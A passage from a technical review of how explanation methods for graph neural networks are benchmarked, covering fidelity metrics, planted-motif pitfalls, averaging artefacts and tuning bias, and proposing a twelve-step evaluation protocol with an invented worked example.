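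Kosan and colleagues found similar reversals in graph classification, where they measured how often an explanation alone preserved the prediction. RCExplainer did exceptionally well on MUTAG, a set of molecules, but poorly on IMDB-B, whose graphs link actors who appeared in films together, and on Graph-SST2, which contains sentences from film reviews. GNNExplainer's performance also differed between Reddit-B, a set of online discussions, and the molecules of MUTAG and NCI1. Kosan and colleagues still recommend both explainers as general choices.

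GNNExplainer may have won partly because the eBay test nodes include only frauds that the model caught. The rankings also depend on the data and the models.

### Labels that depend on nearby structure

In BA-House, a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a house and, if so, on its position in the house. The other nodes in the house are at most two links away. Personalized PageRank uses a random walk that favours edges near the target node, so it finds much of the house without using the model.

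In Cora, a paper's class may depend on a few neighbours with informative words. Personalized PageRank can't distinguish them from the other neighbours because its random walk uses only the links. On the public datasets, it failed to find edges whose removal changed the prediction. It was among the better methods for Fid−, but most explainers had a Fid− close to 0 on those datasets.

### Informative node features

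Every node in the synthetic graphs has the same features, so an explainer can't benefit from recognizing which features are important. Amara and colleagues conclude that tests on these graphs don't show the strength of gradient-based methods.

Nerini and colleagues scored features and edges separately on what they call pertinence, the share of steps at which altering the input in the explainer's order lowers the model's output more than altering it in a random order. For node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on features but 0.54 on edges. Deconvolution, a gradient method with a modified backward pass, scored 0.58 on features and 0.84 on edges. An evaluator who deletes only edges would therefore prefer Deconvolution, even on a dataset where the features matter most.

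Amara and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's success on eBay to its separate masks for edges and features. That can't be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer also uses separate masks on the public datasets and didn't rank first there.

The eBay graph also puts Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. The method multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is zero here. Payment tokens and addresses have all-zero features, so they always score zero. Every edge joins one of these nodes to a transaction, and Amara and colleagues give an edge the average score of its two ends, so all the edges of one transaction get the same score. Integrated Gradients then can't rank the edge to a suspicious payment token above the edge to a harmless address. Saliency doesn't have this problem, because a gradient can be large even where the feature is zero.

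### Size and density

The datasets behind the reversals in GNNX-BENCH differ greatly in size, as these averages show.

| Dataset | Nodes per graph | Edges per graph | Links per node | Features per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 18 | 20 | 2.2 | 7 |
| IMDB-B | 20 | 97 | 9.8 | 136 |
| Graph-SST2 | 10 | 9 | 1.8 | 768 |
| Reddit-B | 430 | 498 | 2.3 | 3,063 |

More edges make the search harder. There are about 185,000 ways to choose ten edges from 20, but about 13 trillion from 97. An explainer that scores edges one at a time may work well on the first task but miss important combinations in the second.

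Density can't explain all of RCExplainer's results, though. It did poorly on IMDB-B, the densest of these datasets, and also on Graph-SST2, the sparsest. In Graph-SST2, each word has 768 features and the average sentence has only nine edges, so the words may matter more than the links between them. These influences all change at once from one dataset to the next, so an evaluator would have to vary one at a time to separate them, for example by adding edges to the same graphs and retraining the model.

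### Class balance

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) presents a benchmark of 50,000 molecules in which class balance varies widely between tasks. In one task, the network predicts whether a molecule contains boron, and 97.8% of the molecules don't. Deleting atoms can't add boron, so a network that has learned to detect it will keep predicting "no boron" for these molecules whatever the evaluator removes. Even a perfect explainer would therefore have a label-counting Fid+ of only about 0.02 over the whole dataset. In the halogen task (fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine), 55.9% of molecules are positive, so the same explainer could reach about 0.56.

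Rare classes also make a model's accuracy misleading. Only 1.48% of eBay transactions are fraudulent, so a model that called every transaction legitimate would be right 98.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the network that Amara and colleagues explained. Their reported precision of 0.566 and recall of 0.70 are consistent with that accuracy only if they are averages over the two classes. If the test set has the same share of frauds, the network caught about 44% of them, and about one in seven of its fraud alerts was correct. GNNExplainer's win would then apply to fewer than half of the frauds, probably the more obvious ones.

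### Predictions that barely change

Removing edges hardly changes some predictions. When Kosan and colleagues tested counterfactual explainers, RCExplainer changed 60% of MUTAG predictions by altering about one edge per molecule. On Proteins it changed only 4%, and another method, CF², changed none.

The ranking can change too. On MUTAG, RCExplainer beat CLEAR, which generates altered graphs with a neural network. On AIDS, CLEAR changed more predictions (16% compared with 9%), but it made about 165 edits per graph, while the average AIDS molecule has 16 edges. These failures could be due to poor searches, but the AIDS result suggests that the predictions themselves are hard to change. If they are, all explainers will have a low Fid+, and small differences will determine their order.

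### Accuracy and architecture

An explainer can't find a pattern that the model never learned. Proszewska and colleagues trained several architectures to detect indoles, which contain two particular rings joined along one edge. A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had an F1 score of 67%, compared with 98% for a graph isomorphism network (GIN). F1 combines precision and recall, and is weighted here by class size.

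Better models generally had better explanations on this task (correlation 0.80) and on ring counting (0.93). The correlations were near zero for detecting single atoms, where nearly every model was almost perfect, so there was little variation to compare.

The best explainer can differ between two accurate models. On Cora, Amara and colleagues found that Saliency's Fid− was worse with a graph convolutional network, Integrated Gradients did much better with GIN, and GNNExplainer did well only with GAT. Fid+ was more consistent across architectures. Their main ranking uses only graph convolutional networks, so its results on sufficiency (Fid−) may not apply to other architectures.

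### Five pitfalls of planted motifs

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) identify five problems with motif benchmarks: bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, weak models and mismatched architectures. Each can make an explainer's score for matching the motif wrong or uninformative.

A bias term lets a network predict one class by default. If every graph contains either a house or a cycle, the network needs to detect only houses and can predict "cycle" when there isn't one. The benchmark still treats the cycle as the correct explanation for those graphs, although the network didn't use it to make the prediction.

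When evidence is redundant, the network needs only part of the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues make a similar point about BA-Shapes, where the full house isn't always the best explanation because a smaller motif can be enough. An explainer that returns exactly the edges the network used is then penalized for omitting the rest of the motif.

Personalized PageRank succeeds because the correct explanations are trivial, usually just the nearest edges. A weak model, like the GAT on indoles, may not have learned the pattern at all.

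A mismatched architecture can make learning impossible. In each layer, a GAT averages the vectors of each node's neighbours, using weights that add up to 1. If all nodes start with the same features, as in the synthetic graphs used by Amara and colleagues, every node gets the same average and therefore the same prediction. Low accuracy would reveal this failure, but a milder mismatch could leave the network accurate while it relies on something other than the motif.

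Faber and colleagues also provide three replacement benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. In the infection task, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so the evidence is the path between them, and choosing the nearest edges isn't enough. Amara and colleagues recommend these benchmarks alongside real data, but for synthetic data their own tests used only the older motif graphs.

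### Did the network use the motif?

Amara et al. and Nerini et al. argue that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, even if that differs from the pattern people planted in the data. Kosan et al., however, call for more datasets with ground-truth explanations, because explainers with good scores often selected subgraphs that people found unconvincing. Planted ground truth is useful for judging faithfulness only if the model relies on it.

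Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without recognizing the motifs that distinguish the classes. In BA2Motifs, one of their datasets, each graph has 25 nodes and contains either a five-node cycle or a house. The graphs with a cycle have 25 edges, so their nodes have an average of 2 × 25/25 = 2 links. A house has one more edge than the cycle, which raises the average to 2 × 26/25 = 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average alone. The same shortcut works on two of their other three datasets.

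Three networks were trained until they classified every graph correctly, and their explanations were compared with two possible ground truths (the planted motif, and the nodes with more than three links, which raise the average). The graph echo state network (GESN) keeps most of its weights random, while GIN and a graph convolution (GC) network learn theirs. The explainer CAM measures how much each node contributes to the final output. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

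| Network | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, many links | CAM, motif | CAM, many links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Results from both explainers suggest that GESN used the shortcut and GIN used the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GC also relies more on the planted rule, but both of GC's scores on this dataset are higher for the shortcut.

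Using explainers to find out what a network learned is also somewhat circular, since a benchmark is supposed to test whether explainers can do this. On a dataset with planted grids, Integrated Gradients suggested that GIN used the shortcut, while CAM suggested the grid. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients favour nodes with many links when the features are uninformative. A more direct test would be to add one edge to the base of a graph with a cycle and check whether the prediction changes. The extra edge raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house.

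The choice of network also affects how explainers rank when scored against the motif. On BA2Motifs, GNNExplainer tied with CAM at 0.843 for GC, but scored 0.367 for GESN, below the random baseline of 0.512. Fontanesi and colleagues considered GNNExplainer unreliable and left it out of the comparison with the shortcut, so we can't tell whether its low score for GESN was due to a bad explanation or the wrong ground truth.

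### Ground truth for 50,000 molecules

Proszewska and colleagues labelled real molecules with explicit rules, so the cause of each label is known. They sampled 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and created seven tasks. Three test for boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. The other four test for indoles, for any of 480 patterns (called PAINS) that cause false alarms in drug screening, for more than four rings, and for a ring of more than six atoms. The rules determine which atoms and bonds belong to the explanation.

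In a molecule without boron, no atom matters more than another for the boron task, so the ground-truth explanation is empty. A top-10 rule would still select ten edges, so Proszewska and colleagues check for outliers among the scores instead. A score is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) below the lower quartile or above the upper one. A molecule gets 1 if there are no outliers and 0 otherwise.

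For molecules that contain the pattern, the score measures how well the explainer ranks relevant atoms above irrelevant ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives average results for GIN. The random row is calculated for independent scores between 0 and 1, which almost never contain an outlier by this rule.

| Explainer | No relevant atoms | Some relevant atoms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
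| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random | about 1.00 | 0.50 | about 0.75 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Gradient-based methods were generally better at finding a pattern that was present, but they often highlighted atoms when there was nothing to find. An uninformative explainer can easily pass the outlier test. Only three of the 14 explainers that score atoms have a higher mean of the two results than random scores would. Proszewska and colleagues rightly give priority to the separate results and warn that the mean can hide a weakness.

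The mix of molecules in a dataset can also determine which explainer ranks higher. Pooling these two results, weighted by the number of molecules of each kind, would put Guided Backpropagation ahead of SubgraphX only if more than about 80% of the molecules contained the pattern.

Proszewska and colleagues tested whether GIN used the intended atoms by replacing them with carbon. GIN's F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles, which is strong evidence that it relied on those atoms. For PAINS, F1 fell from 94% to 40%, so GIN could still recognize some of these molecules from what remained.

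Explainers did worst on the two ring tasks, where this check was not run. The model may be part of the problem. GIN's weighted F1 for large rings was 93%, but only 5.7% of molecules have a large ring, so always answering "no" would score about 92%. The published averages imply an F1 of about 44% on the molecules with large rings. Restricting the evaluation to correct predictions barely changed the explanation scores, but this doesn't rule out the model as a cause, because a network can be right about a molecule without using the ring.

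### Averaging across datasets

Authors often average each explainer's scores over all datasets to get a single ranking. The invented example below gives Fid+ scores for explainers X and Y on two datasets. "Full removal" is the drop in probability when the evaluator deletes every edge.

| Dataset | Random baseline | Full removal | X | Y | X, rescaled | Y, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
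| B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Mean | | | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

X leads on the plain mean. But random explanations already score 0.45 on A, and no explainer can do much on B if deleting everything lowers the probability by only 0.20. The last two columns rescale each score so that the random baseline is 0 and full removal is 1, a similar idea to normalised comprehensiveness for text:

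$$\frac{\mathrm{Fid}^+ - R}{U - R}$$

Here $R$ is the random baseline and $U$ is the drop after full removal. On A, X's score becomes (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.45) = 0.33. Y now has the highest mean score because it achieves most of the possible drop on B.

The new ranking depends on the chosen limits. If full removal on B gave a drop above 0.29 instead of 0.20, X would lead again. Full removal also deletes the evidence against the predicted class, so deleting a well-chosen subset can lower the probability further and push the rescaled score above 1. In a large graph, even the best ten edges may produce only a small part of the full drop. A perfect explainer would then score far below 1, and differences in graph size would still affect the average.

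Small ranges magnify noise, as they do with normalised comprehensiveness. Even without noise, rescaling gives a 0.06 difference in probability on B more weight than a 0.10 difference on A. This is reasonable for judging how well explainers use the available evidence, but less so for judging the size of the effect on the model's output.

Pertinence doesn't need an upper limit because it measures only how often an explainer's order beats a random one, not by how much. Nerini and colleagues count ties as losses, so an explainer can score below 0.5 without being worse than random.

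Average ranks have a similar weakness. Suppose explainer X ranks first on dataset A and second on dataset B, while explainer Y does the opposite, so they tie at 1.5. An evaluator then adds two more explainers that score between X and Y on A but below both on B. Y falls to fourth on A, and the average ranks become 1.5 for X and 2.5 for Y. X now appears better, although neither explainer's scores have changed.

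Any average across datasets depends on which datasets are chosen. The ten public datasets used by Amara and colleagues include three citation networks, three sets of university web pages and two sets of Wikipedia pages. If explainers behave similarly on related datasets, averaging over all ten counts much the same evidence several times. It also gives Cornell, a set of 183 web pages with only about 37 in its test split, as much weight as Facebook, which has 22,470 pages. Averaging within each group of related datasets first would reduce the repetition, but it would raise the weight of Actor, where the model was usually wrong, from a tenth to a fifth.

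## What does a fair comparison of explainers require in practice?

The explanation size, test nodes, removal method and averaging method can each change which explainer ranks first, so an experimenter should choose them all before seeing any scores. The protocol below lists these decisions in the order they come up. It also works for text, with tokens in place of edges and no distance baseline.

### The protocol

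1. State the question: does the explanation have to account for the model's prediction or for the true label, and how many edges can its reader take in? Different questions can have different winners.
2. Freeze the trained model and report its accuracy on held-out data for each class. Bad scores may be the model's fault and not the explainer's.
3. Fix the targets in advance, use the same ones for every explainer, and publish the list. Anyone who picks targets after seeing scores can pick the ones that suit a favourite.
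4. Use one removal operator and one unit of selection (edges, nodes or whole words). The same explanation can get a very different Fid+ if the evaluator deletes nodes instead of edges.
5. Convert all soft masks to hard masks by the same rule. Otherwise the scores partly measure how each explainer scales its weights.
6. Score a grid of budgets that includes the size from step 1. Two explainers can swap places between five edges and 20.
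7. Include a random baseline, one that ranks edges by distance from the target, and a simple gradient method. An expensive explainer should beat all three.
8. Report Fid+ and Fid− separately. A combined score can be the same for explanations with opposite weaknesses.
9. Add a check for distribution shift, such as robust fidelity or a comparison of networks trained with different seeds. The model may be reacting to a strange input and not to missing evidence.
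10. Give a paired confidence interval for each difference that matters. Pairing makes the comparison more precise.
11. Report each dataset before any average. An average can favour an explainer that loses on most of the datasets.
12. Report running time and tuning effort, including the number of settings tried for each explainer. A small lead may come from a longer search for good settings.

### A specimen result

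All the numbers in this example are invented. A two-layer network classifies papers in a large citation graph with 81% accuracy. The evaluator draws 200 test papers at random from those with more than 20 edges in their computation graphs, and keeps them at least five hops apart. The main budget is ten edges, because that is how many the reader can take in. The evaluator measures fidelity by counting how many predicted labels change, and tuned explainers A and B on 100 other papers.

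| Method | Fid+ at 5, 10, 20 edges | Fid− at 5, 10, 20 edges | Seconds per target | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 | under 0.01 | none |
| Distance | 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.16, 0.12 | under 0.01 | none |
| Saliency | 0.30, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.01 | none |
| Explainer A | 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.25, 0.17, 0.12 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Explainer B | 0.31, 0.46, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.08 | 40 | 20 |

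In the removal test at five edges, A alone changed the prediction for 34 targets and B alone for 12, so the paired difference in Fid+ is (34 − 12)/200 = 0.11.

| Edges | Fid+, A minus B | 95% interval | Fid−, A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| 20 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 |

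At ten edges, B's edges reproduce the prediction better on their own, but the results don't show which explainer is better at finding edges the prediction depends on. The characterization score would not reflect B's advantage, because it is 0.61 for both.

The shift check weakens the result for Fid−. Suppose the evaluator trains the same network with five different seeds, and the five copies agree on 95% of the original inputs, 92% of inputs with the explanation removed, and only 70% of inputs containing only the explanation. Much of the Fid− score then depends on chance in training, so B's advantage needs a second test.

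A is the better choice for a reader who wants five edges whose removal changes the prediction. B gives that reader no advantage over Saliency, since its Fid+ at five edges is about the same and it takes 4,000 times as long. B is ahead at 20 edges, but the table contains six comparisons, and only the two differences at five edges would remain significant after correcting for all six. The results don't support a general claim that A or B is the better explainer, even for this network.

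### Tuning on the metric that keeps score

An explainer can gain an unfair advantage if its designers choose its settings on the same targets they later use to score it. Suppose they try 20 settings, each with a true Fid+ of 0.50. On 100 targets, each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 0.59 on average, but the setting that produced it would score about 0.50 on new targets. The inflation is smaller in practice because the settings are scored on the same targets and so tend to score high or low together, but a rival with fixed settings doesn't benefit from it.

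Tuning explainers on different targets from those used to score them removes this inflation. Kubo and colleagues chose the settings for RAW-Explainer and the methods they compared it with on validation queries, then scored them all on test queries. The tuning targets should come from a different part of the graph than the test targets, as should the targets used to train explainers.

Separate targets don't help when the explainer maximizes the evaluation metric on each test target. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) search for subgraphs that score well on fidelity, resemblance to familiar motifs, and stability when the graph changes slightly, with weights set by the user. They measure fidelity with the characterization score, which dominates at the default weights and contributes over 20 times as much as motif resemblance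 on MUTAG. They then use the same score to compare their method with SubgraphX, which searches for high Shapley values instead.

When a method searches directly for high fidelity, a win on fidelity shows mainly that the search worked, though the method is doing its job if high fidelity is what users want. With enough computing time, trying every subgraph would beat any explainer on this test, but some of the winning subgraphs would be odd inputs that happen to suit the model.

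*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compares methods that add or remove edges to change a prediction. Its random baseline tries combinations of up to two additions and two deletions until the prediction changes. On a version of BA-2motifs with a third class for damaged motifs, the baseline changed every prediction with a single edit, which is a perfect result by both success rate and size. But only 24% of its edits touched the motif that determines the label, compared with 59% for CF².

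Explainers that optimize the measure used to score them have an advantage. An evaluator can reduce it by adding a measure that none of the explainers optimizes, such as fidelity under a different removal operator, and by giving every search the same number of model runs. The paper should also state each explainer's objective next to its score, including GNNExplainer's, which is close to what Fid− measures.

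### Software defaults

Different libraries can compute different quantities under the same protocol. PyTorch Geometric and DIG both provide explainers and metrics for graph networks, but the fidelity function in release 2.6 of PyTorch Geometric counts changed labels, while DIG's averages the signed drop in probability. For the invented molecule, PyTorch Geometric gives a Fid+ of 1 and DIG gives 0.60. GraphXAI uses the faithfulness measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

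The treatment of soft masks can matter even more. Unless the user sets a threshold, PyTorch Geometric multiplies messages by the soft mask for Fid− and by one minus the mask for Fid+. In the citation example, every edge is then partly present, and halving all the weights can change the fidelity without changing how the edges rank. Setting a hard top-k threshold fixes this, although the function counts each direction of a link as a separate edge.

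DIG's version of SubgraphX sets the features of excluded nodes to zero by default, as Yuan and colleagues did. Researchers who then score its explanations by deleting edges use one removal rule for the search and another for the evaluation. This may be a sensible test, but they should choose it deliberately.

Combining formulas from different sources can also reverse a score. PyTorch Geometric's characterization function takes a Fid− for which lower is better and subtracts it from 1. Verma and colleagues cite that function but define their own fid− as already subtracted from 1, so higher is better. Their calculation is consistent, but if someone passed their version to the library, a good value of 0.90 would become 0.10, and with a Fid+ of 0.60 the characterization score would fall from 0.72 to 0.17.

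Defaults can change between releases, so "default parameters" isn't a full description. A paper should give the library version, the threshold rule, the removal operator and the search settings.

### Recent evaluations against the protocol

The table compares four recent evaluations on the steps where they differ most.

| Study | Targets | Explanation size | Uncertainty | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
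| Kubo and colleagues | Same test queries for all | Seven budgets, 25 to 1,000 edges | No intervals | Separate |
| Nerini and colleagues | Same 100 for all | Up to 100 changes, until the prediction changes | Spread around averages | Averaged |
| Verma and colleagues | Same for fidelity, different for stability | Four budgets, 6 to 12 edges | Spread between seeds | Separate |
| Villia and colleagues | Only those each method solved | Chosen by each method | No intervals | Separate |

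Nerini and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with about two million explanations across ten tasks. They ran the explainers on the same targets, which would allow paired intervals. They also built a random baseline into their measure of pertinence and reported running times. But their pertinence and compactness measures only delete or replace parts of the input, so neither tests whether an explanation is sufficient by itself. They included only explainers that had an open-source licence and scored both features and edges on every task, which excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Their recommendation of Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, is therefore based on a comparison of only eight explainers.

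The main problem is averaging over models and datasets. When the task was to predict a number for an edge, GraphMask needed an average of 51.3 feature changes to alter the prediction, with a spread of ±68.8. Scores must lie between 0 and 100, so if the spread is a sample standard deviation, it can exceed 58 only when there are two values. Those values would be about 100 and 3, and are most likely the averages for the two regression datasets.

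The same calculation for Input×Gradient (47.9 ± 52.7) gives about 85 and 11. Fewer changes are better, so GraphMask did better on one dataset and worse on the other, whichever way the values pair up. The averages alone, 51.3 and 47.9, make the two methods look nearly equal. Nerini and colleagues advise against using GraphMask at all. Its poor results elsewhere support that advice, but it may have been the better choice on one of these datasets.

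Kubo and colleagues come closest to the full protocol. Their main score is the mean reciprocal rank of the missing entity. A query scores 1 if the model ranks that entity first and 1/4 if it ranks it fourth. On WN18RR, a knowledge graph of relations between word meanings, they also report Fid+ and Fid− separately, based on changes in this score. Because they test several edge budgets, their results show that the best explainer changes with the size of the explanation. RAW-Explainer leads on both measures from 25 to 100 edges. From 300 edges up, PGExplainer leads on Fid+, while PaGE-Link, which looks for paths, leads on Fid−.

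The RAW-Explainer paper includes a baseline test that could substantially weaken its own claim, which few papers do. On WN18RR with 25 edges, a random walk that starts at the query and ignores the model scored 0.384, compared with 0.455 for RAW-Explainer. With RAW-Explainer's settings, which include starting points taken from the model's top two predictions, the random walk scored 0.457. At larger budgets, RAW-Explainer matched or slightly beat it. Most of the original lead on this dataset therefore came from good settings and starting points, and little came from the learned mask.

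Kubo and colleagues also checked for distribution shift. On NELL-995, another knowledge graph, deleting a random 10% of edges cut the original model's score from 0.462 to 0.130. A copy trained with missing edges fell only from 0.472 to 0.455, so lost information can't explain most of the original model's drop. They use a more robust copy while searching for explanations, but they score the results on the original model. The original is the right model to explain, but its scores on explanations of 25 edges may partly reflect how badly it handles incomplete graphs. They argue that the comparison is still fair because every explainer faces the same conditions. That holds only if the shift affects all the explainers equally, but a connected explanation may resemble the model's training data more than a scattered one does.

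Verma and colleagues accept a lead for their method only if it is more than three times the two methods' combined spread across random seeds. At six edges on MUTAG, one version of their method led SubgraphX by 0.041 against a threshold of 0.032, and the other led by 0.031 against a threshold of 0.041, so they accept only the first. This test doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of graphs. They also report that SubgraphX won at small budgets on BA-2Motif and at every budget on BAMultiShapes, another synthetic dataset.

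Their method also receives a library of motifs that SubgraphX doesn't have. They reran it on MUTAG without the library and found no detectable change in fidelity, which is a good way to check whether an unequal input affects the results. They disclose that the model accuracies, such as 79.8% on MUTAG, include the graphs used for training.

Villia and colleagues publish separate results for each dataset, along with training and running times, which differ enormously. On Graph-SST5, a set of film-review sentences, D4Explainer took almost 31 hours to train, while RSGG-CE, which generates altered graphs with a neural network, took 14 seconds. The weakness is that they average fidelity only over the graphs for which a method changed the prediction, so any hard graphs it fails on are left out of its average.

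On BA-4Motifs, a synthetic dataset with four classes, CF² has the highest fidelity of the six methods, 0.95, but it succeeded on only 61% of graphs. D4Explainer scored 0.89 and succeeded on all of them. These averages over successes are useful, but they compare the methods on different graphs. Counting each failure as no drop in probability is also useful, and it scores every method on the same graphs. CF² then falls to 0.61 × 0.95 = 0.58, the lowest of the six, and D4Explainer ranks first with 0.89.

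They omit the random baseline for node classification because random edits near the target are likely to change the prediction anyway. But if random edits often succeed, readers need that baseline to see how much better the explainers do.

In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) present AIM, a framework for comparing the explanations of different models, including networks designed to be interpretable. AIM therefore can't keep one model frozen. They point out that differences in raw outputs are unreliable across models whose outputs have different scales, and they convert importance scores to subgraphs by common threshold rules. AIM has ten measures, covering sufficiency, necessity, robustness and agreement with ground truth. Of 16 earlier evaluations that they list as measuring sufficiency, 14 made no allowance for distribution shift.

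AIM leaves out sparsity because rewarding short explanations can favour ones that omit important features. That's a good argument against including sparsity in a score, but not against matching or reporting explanation sizes. Without either, an explainer can raise its sufficiency score just by returning larger explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth also used AIM's results to design a new model, xGKN. Any improvement xGKN shows on AIM's measures should be confirmed with a measure that wasn't used to design it.

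### When computing time is short

An evaluation can state the question, fix the targets, separate Fid+ from Fid−, pair the results and list each dataset without generating any extra explanations, so there's no good reason to skip these steps. The random, distance and gradient baselines also take very little compute.

Scoring also takes little compute compared with generating explanations. In the specimen, scoring five methods at three budgets with two tests on 200 targets takes 6,000 runs of the model. Explainer B takes about 2.2 hours to explain the 200 targets, and tuning it took ten times as long (20 settings on 100 tuning papers at 40 seconds each, or about 22 hours). The first way to reduce the time is therefore to try fewer settings, with the same limit for every explainer. Trying five settings would cut B's tuning to under six hours.

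Using fewer targets reduces precision more. With 50 targets instead of 200, the intervals would be about twice as wide, and even A's lead at five edges would no longer be clear. If one explainer is too slow for the full set, the evaluator can score every method on a small random subset, score the faster ones on all 200 targets too, and report both sets of results. The shift check can also use a subset, at the main budget only.

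Evaluators can stop repeated measurements early. For each target, Nerini and colleagues compare the explainer's order with up to 100 random orders. They begin checking whether to stop after 30, and on average they needed 35 to 40. They stop when the standard error of the average result falls below about 0.026, or when that average differs significantly from 0.5, the value for chance. The first rule is safer, because checking for significance after every trial makes a false positive more likely.

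They also describe a faster way to measure stability. Comparing 100 separate pairs of explanations takes 200 runs of the explainer, but 15 runs provide 105 pairs if each explanation is compared with all the others. These pairs overlap, so they contain less information than 105 independent ones. For a slow explainer such as B, however, this cuts the time for each target from over two hours to ten minutes.
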